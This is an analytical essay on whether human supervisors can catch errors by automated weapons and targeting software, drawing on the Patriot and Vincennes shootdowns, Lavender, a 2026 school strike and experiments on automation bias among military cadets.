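Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them by flight path and other features. In semi-automatic mode, a soldier has to authorise every launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a soldier stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three crew members.

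The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's descent matched the computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The profile was "very broad" because it covered missiles from all over the world, not just the types Iraq was known to have.

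The crew's radar display showed a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They checked it with an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer because its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

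The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched, as their rules allowed. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Firing on the Tornado was a commission error, because the crew followed a wrong classification. They did not quite approve it automatically, since they looked for evidence that could have changed their minds. But neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with broken equipment answers the identification query, so the crew could not tell them apart by the lack of a reply. The crew had a minute, far longer than drivers usually get to take over from a car. Extra time helps a supervisor only if it brings new evidence and the supervisor is willing to wait for it.

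After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Batteries left their computers in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes this arrangement in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

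Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but the computers were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

Keeping the launchers on standby had in effect put a human back in the loop. This safeguard failed because the officer approved an attack without realising it. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. Making a weapon wait for permission is therefore a safe default only if nobody can give permission by accident.

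An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and none did any damage. The board traced the shootdowns of friendly aircraft to several weaknesses. The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and batteries received too little information from other radars. Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

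American Patriot units fired on 11 occasions and hit friendly aircraft on two of them, or 18 percent. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the units wrongly fired on only about one in every 20,000 friendly flights. As with hospital alerts, false alarms made up a high share of the engagements largely because real threats were so rare.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, examined why the crews didn't question the system. Tests before the war had shown that its software sometimes misclassified objects, but the crews' training never covered this. The Army drilled them in fixed routines and tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army also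 admitted in a briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

Hawley has a stake in this explanation because he had warned the Army about such problems in 1992, but the official inquiries support it. After the war, the general in charge of air-defence training asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

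The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and had them practise on cases like those in Iraq. But it did not lengthen training much, and it kept rotating people out before they became experts. Hawley reported in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when they faced situations they had not rehearsed. He doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system, and thinks that one with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. But he does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that checked every target.

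### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, missiles and displays. Aegis has an automatic mode much like Patriot's, but in this case the captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and that the crew failed to take this in. The official record supports the claim that Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but not that it identified the aircraft as civilian. In a review included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that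 Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, which was a matter for human judgment, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not a fighter. But the sensor data were accurate and contradicted some of what the crew believed.

| | What the crew believed | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | An Iranian F-14 fighter | An Airbus; Aegis could not tell the type |
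| IFF signal | A military code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s | The Airbus was not sending this code; the ship may have picked it up from another aircraft near the airport |
| Altitude | Descending in the last half minute or so before the decision to fire | Above 13,000 feet when the ship fired |
| Position | Suspiciously far (3 to 4 miles) from the centre of the air corridor | Inside the corridor, which was 20 miles wide |

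The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* adds that, according to the investigators, the airliner was climbing.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The airliner was flying towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide what to do after he learned of the possible threat. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed that it was an F-14.

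Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then an officer began reporting that it was descending, and within 20 to 30 seconds of the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire. The information was in the system but hard to see at a glance. Crowe recommended exploring ways to show on the ship's large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and to separate crucial information from the rest.

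Crowe concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably and that none of the crew's errors had been decisive, because an attacker could also have flown in the corridor or sent a civilian signal. He put most of the blame on Iran for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it. Crowe was a senior officer assessing his own forces, and he had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor. His argument is partly persuasive, since an unidentified aircraft was flying straight at a ship in battle. It is harder to accept that a report of a descent made no difference in the last half minute, and Crowe admitted that it could have strengthened a decision Rogers was already forming.

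The crew may have been reading correct data about the wrong aircraft. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines whether they confused the number the computer had assigned to Flight 655 with another plane's. If so, the system's design deserves part of the blame. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military acquires and develops software contributed to both this disaster and the Patriot shootdowns.

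The Vincennes crew's worst mistake, about the altitude, contradicted what the machine had recorded. The case is a counterexample to the idea that supervisors go wrong mainly by trusting machines too much. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army, which taught Patriot crews to rely on the system, with the Navy, which had sailors do more of the work of identifying aircraft and warned them that the equipment could fail. The Navy's approach did not make its crews more cautious about firing. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy manual, which says that if time is short and there is no correct IFF response, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

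### Lavender

Lavender is Israeli software that helps analysts find members of Hamas and other armed groups in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on it, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that early in the war, officers often approved a name from Lavender's list after about 20 seconds, which they spent mainly confirming that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that, according to +972, these officers acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that Lavender was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

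The Israeli military denied this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, this was a large-scale commission error, and the approval step failed the test for a real check. At an error rate of 10 percent, a list of 1,000 names would contain 100 wrong ones, and confirming that each target was male would remove only the women and girls among them. A male teacher or police officer whom the software had mistaken for a fighter would pass this check.

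The approval records are not public, so outsiders cannot check either side's account. It is unclear how many officers worked this way, for how long, and what other evidence they had about each person. The 10 percent figure also depends on whom the army counted as a member of Hamas, because a looser definition would make the software look more accurate.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

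The American military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Maven enabled the military to hit 1,000 targets on the first day, and EconoTimes cites another that Maven had recommended the school site. A thousand targets in a day is, on average, about one every minute and a half. That does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared the list before the war. No published account gives the time spent reviewing this target.

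By late October, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry into the strike on an Iranian primary school, so the details come from officials who spoke to reporters. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. Years earlier, American intelligence had recorded the site as a military facility. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

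Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir told reporters that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, this was an omission error, in which staff treated the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound.

Some headlines went further than the findings. The article headlined *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists several causes, including cuts to staff and to the office responsible for protecting civilians. Old data could have led to the same strike without any AI. Maven may have changed how many targets staff could process, and therefore how much time they had to look at a recent photograph of each one.

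David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but it matters more whether that person had any evidence besides the old database entry. A reviewer who compared the target with the same database would have found that everything matched.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir has also upgraded the system to review the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. This should help if the software now has access to records like the 2019 note, but it may give staff more reason to assume that the software has caught every outdated entry.

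As of September, the United States had not officially accepted responsibility, although 凤凰网 reports that some Pentagon officials knew within hours that American forces had hit the school.

### The Chinese ship

The US military also came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN reported the incident on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

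Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation, when military planes were already in the air. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had "almost started a war". The chatbot's answer to the analyst is not publicly known, so the mistake could have come from the software, the analyst's question or the analyst's reading of the answer. How the mistake was found is also not publicly known.

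The case exposes a weakness in relying on the person who gives final approval, although no weapon chose a target here. When a commander decides whether to board, the software's contribution may be hidden in a finished report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to explain where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for anyone to see the source.

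A check eventually caught the error, but very late. If the ship had been the target of a missile instead of a boarding party, there might have been no time to discover it.

### How well the civilian evidence fits

These cases match the hospital evidence more closely than the driving evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong label, much as the radiologists accepted wrong advice about mammograms. In both the reported failure at Minab and the 39-pill overdose in San Francisco, people seem to have relied on a record that repeated the original mistake.

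None of these accounts describes a supervisor who had stopped watching, as Uber's operator in Tempe had. The Vincennes crew had too much to do, and the Patriot crews reacted promptly to what their displays showed. Boredom may still have dulled the Patriot crews' attention beforehand, as the general suspected. Military investigators rarely have video like Uber's, which showed where the operator was looking, so inattention would be hard to find in the records.

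Telling enemies from allies is also much harder than telling a clear road from a blocked one. Rogers and the crew that shot down the Tornado both feared being hit if they waited, and both followed rules that allowed them to fire in self-defence. This suggests that, at least when defending themselves, even attentive, well-trained military supervisors may allow wrong attacks more readily than drivers allow crashes.

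### The refusals that nobody hears about

All of these cases are public because something went wrong, or nearly did. When an officer rejects a recommended target because it is a school, there are no deaths and no inquiry, so the decision usually stays unknown. A rare exception is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on to his superiors. The case of the Chinese ship became known only because people talked to CNN.

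Some failures also never become public. When a strike kills the wrong person in a place that investigators can't reach, the army may record it as a success. The public cases may therefore overstate how often supervisors fail if many refusals go unreported, or understate it if many mistakes do.

Even the Patriot record, the most complete of these, is not enough to work out how good the crews were at catching errors. They let two wrong engagements through, but the published summaries do not include how many false alarms they rejected. If they rejected 20 during the war, they missed 2 errors in 22, or 9 percent, and if they rejected none, they missed every error. Experimenters plant the errors themselves, so they can count both those that people catch and those that people miss.

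## Do soldiers defer to machines in experiments?

Few experimenters have studied how military participants respond to a machine's advice, and nearly all the participants were cadets, students training to become officers. Cadets were better than civilians at resisting a machine's wrong advice about what a target was. But about half of the cadets changed their answer when an adviser told them whose lives to put first in a war.

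### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned to look at the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The last five were harder because one of the features could be completely hidden.

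After most answers, an adviser offered its own identification and the participant could switch. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted mistakes only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by comparing the picture with a guide.

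| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds right | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their first answer when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

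The two pairs of figures for wrong advice differ mainly because the first is a share of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The second pair counts only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half of the total, which roughly doubles the rates. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. The second pair is the better guide to how people act when the AI is wrong.

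Even the second pair understates how often wrong advice changed people's minds, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them. If people's first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned a correct first answer about one time in ten among cadets and at least one in three among civilians.

The cadets switched their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so they did not defer to machines in particular. They were also much better at the task than the civilians, who scored 52 percent in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer, and some civilians may not have been trying. The gap in switching between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds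 are a rough measure of skill.

### When a robot disagrees at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference among people with no military training. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, they ran a simulated drone mission, first with 135 students and then with 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

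The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58 percent of the time and the online adults 67 percent. The students' accuracy fell from 72 percent on their first answers to 54 percent after the robot disagreed. The online adults' accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than chance.

The researchers showed these participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and the participants said they took the task seriously. They had unlimited time to answer, so time pressure does not explain their deference. They were less likely to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", which suggests some reluctance to kill on the robot's advice.

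Their deference was partly reasonable. On average, they rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and those who reversed had been less confident than those who held firm. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they never learned whether it was right. The only other clue that it was unreliable was that it disagreed with them six times in 12 rounds, while a perfect robot would have disagreed with a typical student three or four times. That difference is hard to notice. Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident colleague.

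The students and online adults had to judge the robot's opinion from memory because the symbol had vanished, while the West Point cadets could check a picture. This difference may explain the results, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. The explanation fits the medical evidence that approvers need something to check the machine against. An officer who glimpsed a figure on a video feed before it went behind a wall is in a position more like the students' than the cadets'.

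### Do cadets reject good advice?

The West Point experiment also seems to show widespread algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues put the rate at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. They concluded that whatever protected the cadets from incorrect advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

These figures can't support that conclusion because they count everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right, including people who had been right from the start. A cadet who correctly called a plane friendly, saw the AI give the same answer and kept it would count as averse to algorithms. Also, the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so the rate could not go much above 50 percent for either group. The cadets probably did reject some good advice, but we can't tell how often from the published counts. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people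 may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

Cadets' stated views suggest that they are wary of AI. More of the West Point cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians clearly leaned toward agreeing. Surveys of American cadets by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the cadets trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about how armies should use and oversee it.

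However, wary attitudes may not change what people do. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a talking robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers (about 4 million deaths).

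Each cadet chose an option and then received written advice from a robot or human adviser to keep total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their choice. Some cadets openly distrusted the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But cadets changed their choice about as often with a robot adviser (20 of 41) as with a human one (10 of 21).

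The adviser then recommended the opposite, to keep civilian deaths as low as possible, and 28 of the 30 changed their choice again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer. Across all 62 cadets, 19 or 20 ended up protecting civilians more than they had at first, and only one protected them less. Many explained their final choice by saying that soldiers, unlike civilians, had signed up to take risks.

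The experiment had no control group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the researchers kept asking. All of them also heard the two recommendations in the same order. With so few cadets, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between robot and human advisers. But even though the cadets did not have to decide in seconds, an adviser they had known for months could still sway their judgment one way and then back.

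### Feeling less responsible

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a machine's help changes how cadets decide to attack and how responsible they feel. In the experiment, 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. A grid on a screen showed groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two thirds of the rounds, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. If the cadet attacked, allies close to the enemy might die.

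In the hard rounds, the cadet had to weigh a certain loss against an uncertain one. For example, attacking might put 20 allies at a 40 percent risk of death, an expected loss of 20 × 0.4 = 8 allies. If holding fire would lose five for certain, it loses fewer lives on average. Cadets did one block of rounds with only a visual aid for judging distance. In another block they also had a scale showing how risky an attack would be, and in a third they had a recommendation to attack or not, based on the lowest expected loss.

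The help made little difference to the cadets' choices. They attacked in about 54 percent of the hard rounds, and this rate did not change significantly with the level of help. Across all rounds, they chose the option with the lowest expected loss 94 percent of the time with the visual aid alone, 93 percent with the risk scale and 96 percent with the recommendation. Only the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was statistically significant.

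Their sense of responsibility changed much more. On a scale from −100 (not responsible at all) to 100 (entirely responsible), the average rating fell from 84 with the visual aid alone to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The researchers also tested the cadets' sense of responsibility indirectly, by asking them to estimate the time between a key press and a tone. People tend to perceive less time between an action and its effect when they feel they caused the effect. The cadets' estimates did not vary significantly with the level of help.

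The fall in reported responsibility is worrying if people who feel less responsible check less carefully, but this pilot can't show whether they do. The software always recommended the option with the lowest expected loss, so the cadets had no wrong advice to catch. The grid also had no civilians.

A later experiment on cadets, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), gave the AI a bias. The cadets again played drone operators, sometimes with no AI, sometimes with an "aggressive" one and sometimes with a "conservative" one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally hard rounds, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than with none. So whoever sets how cautious the software is may also influence the officer who is supposed to check it. This was a simulation, though, and an officer would have stronger doubts about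 killing real people.

### Is training the remedy?

The West Point result is the best evidence that military education protects people from automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's teaching on warfare, decision-making and AI explains the result, though they say they can't prove it.

Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. West Point selects its students. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, while the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were 72 percent male and the civilians 43 percent. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a tiny bonus on their course grade, and those who volunteered may have been the keenest.

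Lessons about AI don't seem to explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. Cadets had much more background in AI, but when Kahn and colleagues analysed the rounds with wrong advice, only being a cadet made a significant difference, not a person's AI background. Something else about cadets, such as skill at the task, motivation or practice in deciding under pressure, may matter more.

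The larger survey does suggest that knowledge of AI affects how often people defer to it. People with the least background in AI switched to the AI's answer about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a modest background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course could make soldiers rely on AI too much.

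The curve is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts switches after both right and wrong advice, so people who switch more often could be correcting more mistakes. In a separate analysis of people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. The highest point on the scale is also based on very few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

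Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while comparable civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Training might teach this habit. Trusting well-tested software more is sensible if the testing is relevant, but in this experiment it was a mistake because the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. An army could make the same mistake with software that passed its tests in a desert and was then used in a city.

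Practice on the software's actual mistakes would probably help more than general lessons about AI. The US Army moved towards this kind of training after the Patriot shootdowns, but crews still struggled with situations they had not rehearsed. Training also did not solve the problem for the doctors or drivers in the civilian trials.

Having people commit to an answer before seeing the machine's advice is not enough either. Both the aircraft and drone tests did this, and participants in the drone test still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. Holbrook and colleagues propose going further by making people deliberate for a set time before the advice appears, or showing it only to those who ask. Such measures reduced over-reliance in an experiment they cite, but the task was planning healthy meals.

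None of these experimenters randomly chose which soldiers received training, so nobody knows how much it would help. Training soldiers seems worth doing, but an army that relies on it to make up for a weapon's errors would be guessing that it helps enough.

### The missing experiment

The West Point test took a typical cadet 12 minutes, so it did not reproduce a long watch, during which people get worse at detecting rare signals. Cadets could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the test measured only commission errors and could not show whether they would notice something the software had missed. No lives or careers depended on their answers.

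Its AI was also wrong about half the time, which is unrealistic for a weapon. Participants got no feedback after the practice rounds, so they could not learn how bad it was. They were like someone using a new tool, while a weapon's supervisor might have watched the same system choose correctly for months.

A better experiment would put trained operators in front of a realistic simulator for whole shifts. The simulated weapon would choose its own targets and attack a few seconds later unless the operator pressed a stop button. Nearly all its choices would be right, but some would be wrong in ways that nobody had described to the operators, and the weapon would give no warning of these mistakes.

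An experiment like this is practical. If the weapon chooses 200 targets in a four-hour shift and 1 in 100 is wrong, each shift contains two errors. Fifty shifts would then produce 100 errors, enough to estimate the share that operators stop to within about 10 percentage points. The experiment would need more shifts if the same few operators worked many of them, because one careless person could distort the result. The researchers would also need to count the correct attacks that operators stopped, since an operator who stopped everything would catch every error.

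One group could supervise the weapon on the loop, as described, and a second could work in the loop. A third could choose targets without the weapon, to show whether supervised weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers alone. Randomly giving half of each group practice on the software's known mistakes would directly test whether training helps, although the researchers would need more shifts to detect a small or moderate benefit.

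No experiment can recreate an operator's knowledge that real people will die. An army could raise the stakes somewhat by including the test in ordinary exercises and recording the results in the operators' files. Some armed forces may already have run trials like this in secret. If so, a government that promises human supervision could support its promise by publishing how many of the planted errors its operators stopped.

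## Could an attentive supervisor make a moral judgment in time?

If an army ran that experiment and its operators stopped every attack on a wrong target, they would have shown that they can catch a weapon's errors. Governments promise more than this when they say a person will supply moral judgment, because an attack can be morally wrong even when the weapon has made no error.

### When the machine is right and the attack is wrong

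In a hypothetical case, a circling drone's software detects a man with a rifle and correctly labels him an enemy fighter. The supervisor agrees and approves the attack, and the drone dives towards the man from 1,000 metres away at 100 metres per second. When it is 600 metres away, he drops the rifle and raises his hands.

The drone will hit the man in six seconds. If sending the video, sending the abort command and turning the drone away take three of those seconds, as in the earlier example, the supervisor has three left to decide. The man is trying to surrender, so the laws of war now forbid the attack, but nothing has malfunctioned, and the software still correctly labels him a fighter. The supervisor has to see that this label no longer justifies killing him.

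Drivers and clinicians seldom have to make a quick moral judgment about what a machine is doing, so studies of them mostly test whether they notice its errors and act on them. Failure in these studies is also evidence about moral judgment, since a supervisor who is looking elsewhere can't judge anything. But success doesn't show that a supervisor would judge well, because he could spot every target the drone mislabels and still let it kill a man who is surrendering.

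Requiring approval doesn't remove the problem. The supervisor was in the loop at first, because the drone needed permission. Once it dived, it would strike unless somebody stopped it, so the supervisor was on the loop for the last ten seconds.

Crews have watched fighters surrender on a screen. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on the Kuwaiti island of Faylaka waved white cloths at an unarmed drone that an American battleship was using to direct its guns. The operators understood, and American forces took the soldiers prisoner. In February 2007 the crew of an American attack helicopter in Iraq radioed that two men they were pursuing wanted to surrender. According to a military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a lawyer replied that people could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men. The laws of war contain no such rule, though a surrender has to be clear. The helicopter crew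 had noticed the gesture and had time to ask about it, so the men died because of a bad judgment rather than a lapse in attention.

### Can anyone deliberate in seconds?

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, argues that a supervisor with only a moment to object can't do the thinking a moral judgment requires. He starts from a standard distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Someone thinking automatically suppresses doubt, invents intentions to fit a story, tends to believe what they are told, and overlooks missing evidence. They may mistake muckrakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or judge a man firing a gun to be hostile when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Deliberation can correct such mistakes, but it takes time and attention, and stress disrupts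 it.

Sharkey, who chairs a campaign group called the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ranks weapons by how much room they leave for deliberation.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person studies the target and decides before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists possible targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
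| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a short time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with nobody involved | Unacceptable |

He rejects both level 3 and level 4, which are roughly the in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements that governments usually offer. He also thinks level 4 undermines the law's presumption in favour of civilians.

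His evidence against level 3 is an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. They were significantly less accurate when the software recommended a single answer and that answer was wrong. This fits the medical studies, but it seems too little evidence to reject every system in which a person approves the software's choice. An officer with time, a separate source of evidence and the freedom to refuse is probably a better check at level 3 than a hurried officer choosing from a ranked list at level 2.

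His example for level 4 is weaker. He blames the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft on the pressure to veto quickly. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and chose to launch, and the officer in the other case gave permission by accident. Missing information and a confusing mode explain those deaths better than time pressure does.

Fast thinking can sometimes be trusted. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, whose work Sharkey relies on, and the psychologist Gary Klein give two conditions for trusting it. The situation must have regular patterns, and the person must have had long practice with feedback on whether they were right. Experienced fire commanders can meet these conditions, but a weapon's supervisor will seldom meet them when judging surrenders, because surrenders are rare and the supervisor may never learn after a strike what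 the person on the screen intended.

### What hurry does to moral decisions

Experiments on hurried moral decisions are more encouraging than Sharkey's argument would suggest. Most use written dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five. Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig's *Time and Moral Judgment* (2011) found that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to refuse to kill, at least in the dilemmas with the strongest moral conflict. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), by Gustav Tinghög and colleagues, tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States and found that time pressure made no difference to their answers. So people who already have the facts can often reach much the same verdict in seconds as they would after reflection.

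A written dilemma states those facts, however, and makes it obvious that the reader faces a moral choice, whereas a supervisor has to work out both from video. John Darley and Daniel Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973) comes closer to the supervisor's situation. They sent 40 students at a Princeton seminary to another building to give a short talk, and on the way each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with only 10 percent of those who had been told they were late.

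Some of the hurried students did not seem to see the man's condition as calling for a decision. Others arrived upset, apparently torn between helping the man and reaching the people waiting for them. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but a supervisor whose commander is waiting for a strike could plausibly react in either way.

Three seconds may therefore be enough to spare the man with his hands up, if the gesture is clear, the supervisor is watching him, and the army has drilled supervisors to abort when they see raised hands. The drill works because somebody has done the moral thinking beforehand, so the supervisor only has to recognise a pattern. It helps much less with an ambiguous gesture, unless the army also tells supervisors to abort when in doubt. And it can't help with questions such as whether killing a commander is worth the likely deaths of a family next door,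 because the answer depends on who is there and what the battle requires that day.

### Does the screen wear judgment down?

Cummings, a professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that supervisors will approach such questions in the right frame of mind. She proposed the idea of the "moral buffer" that the ICRC warned about in a 2004 paper on the design of weapon controls. She argued that if a strike looks like any other computer task, the user can feel distant from the people it kills and treat the software as responsible.

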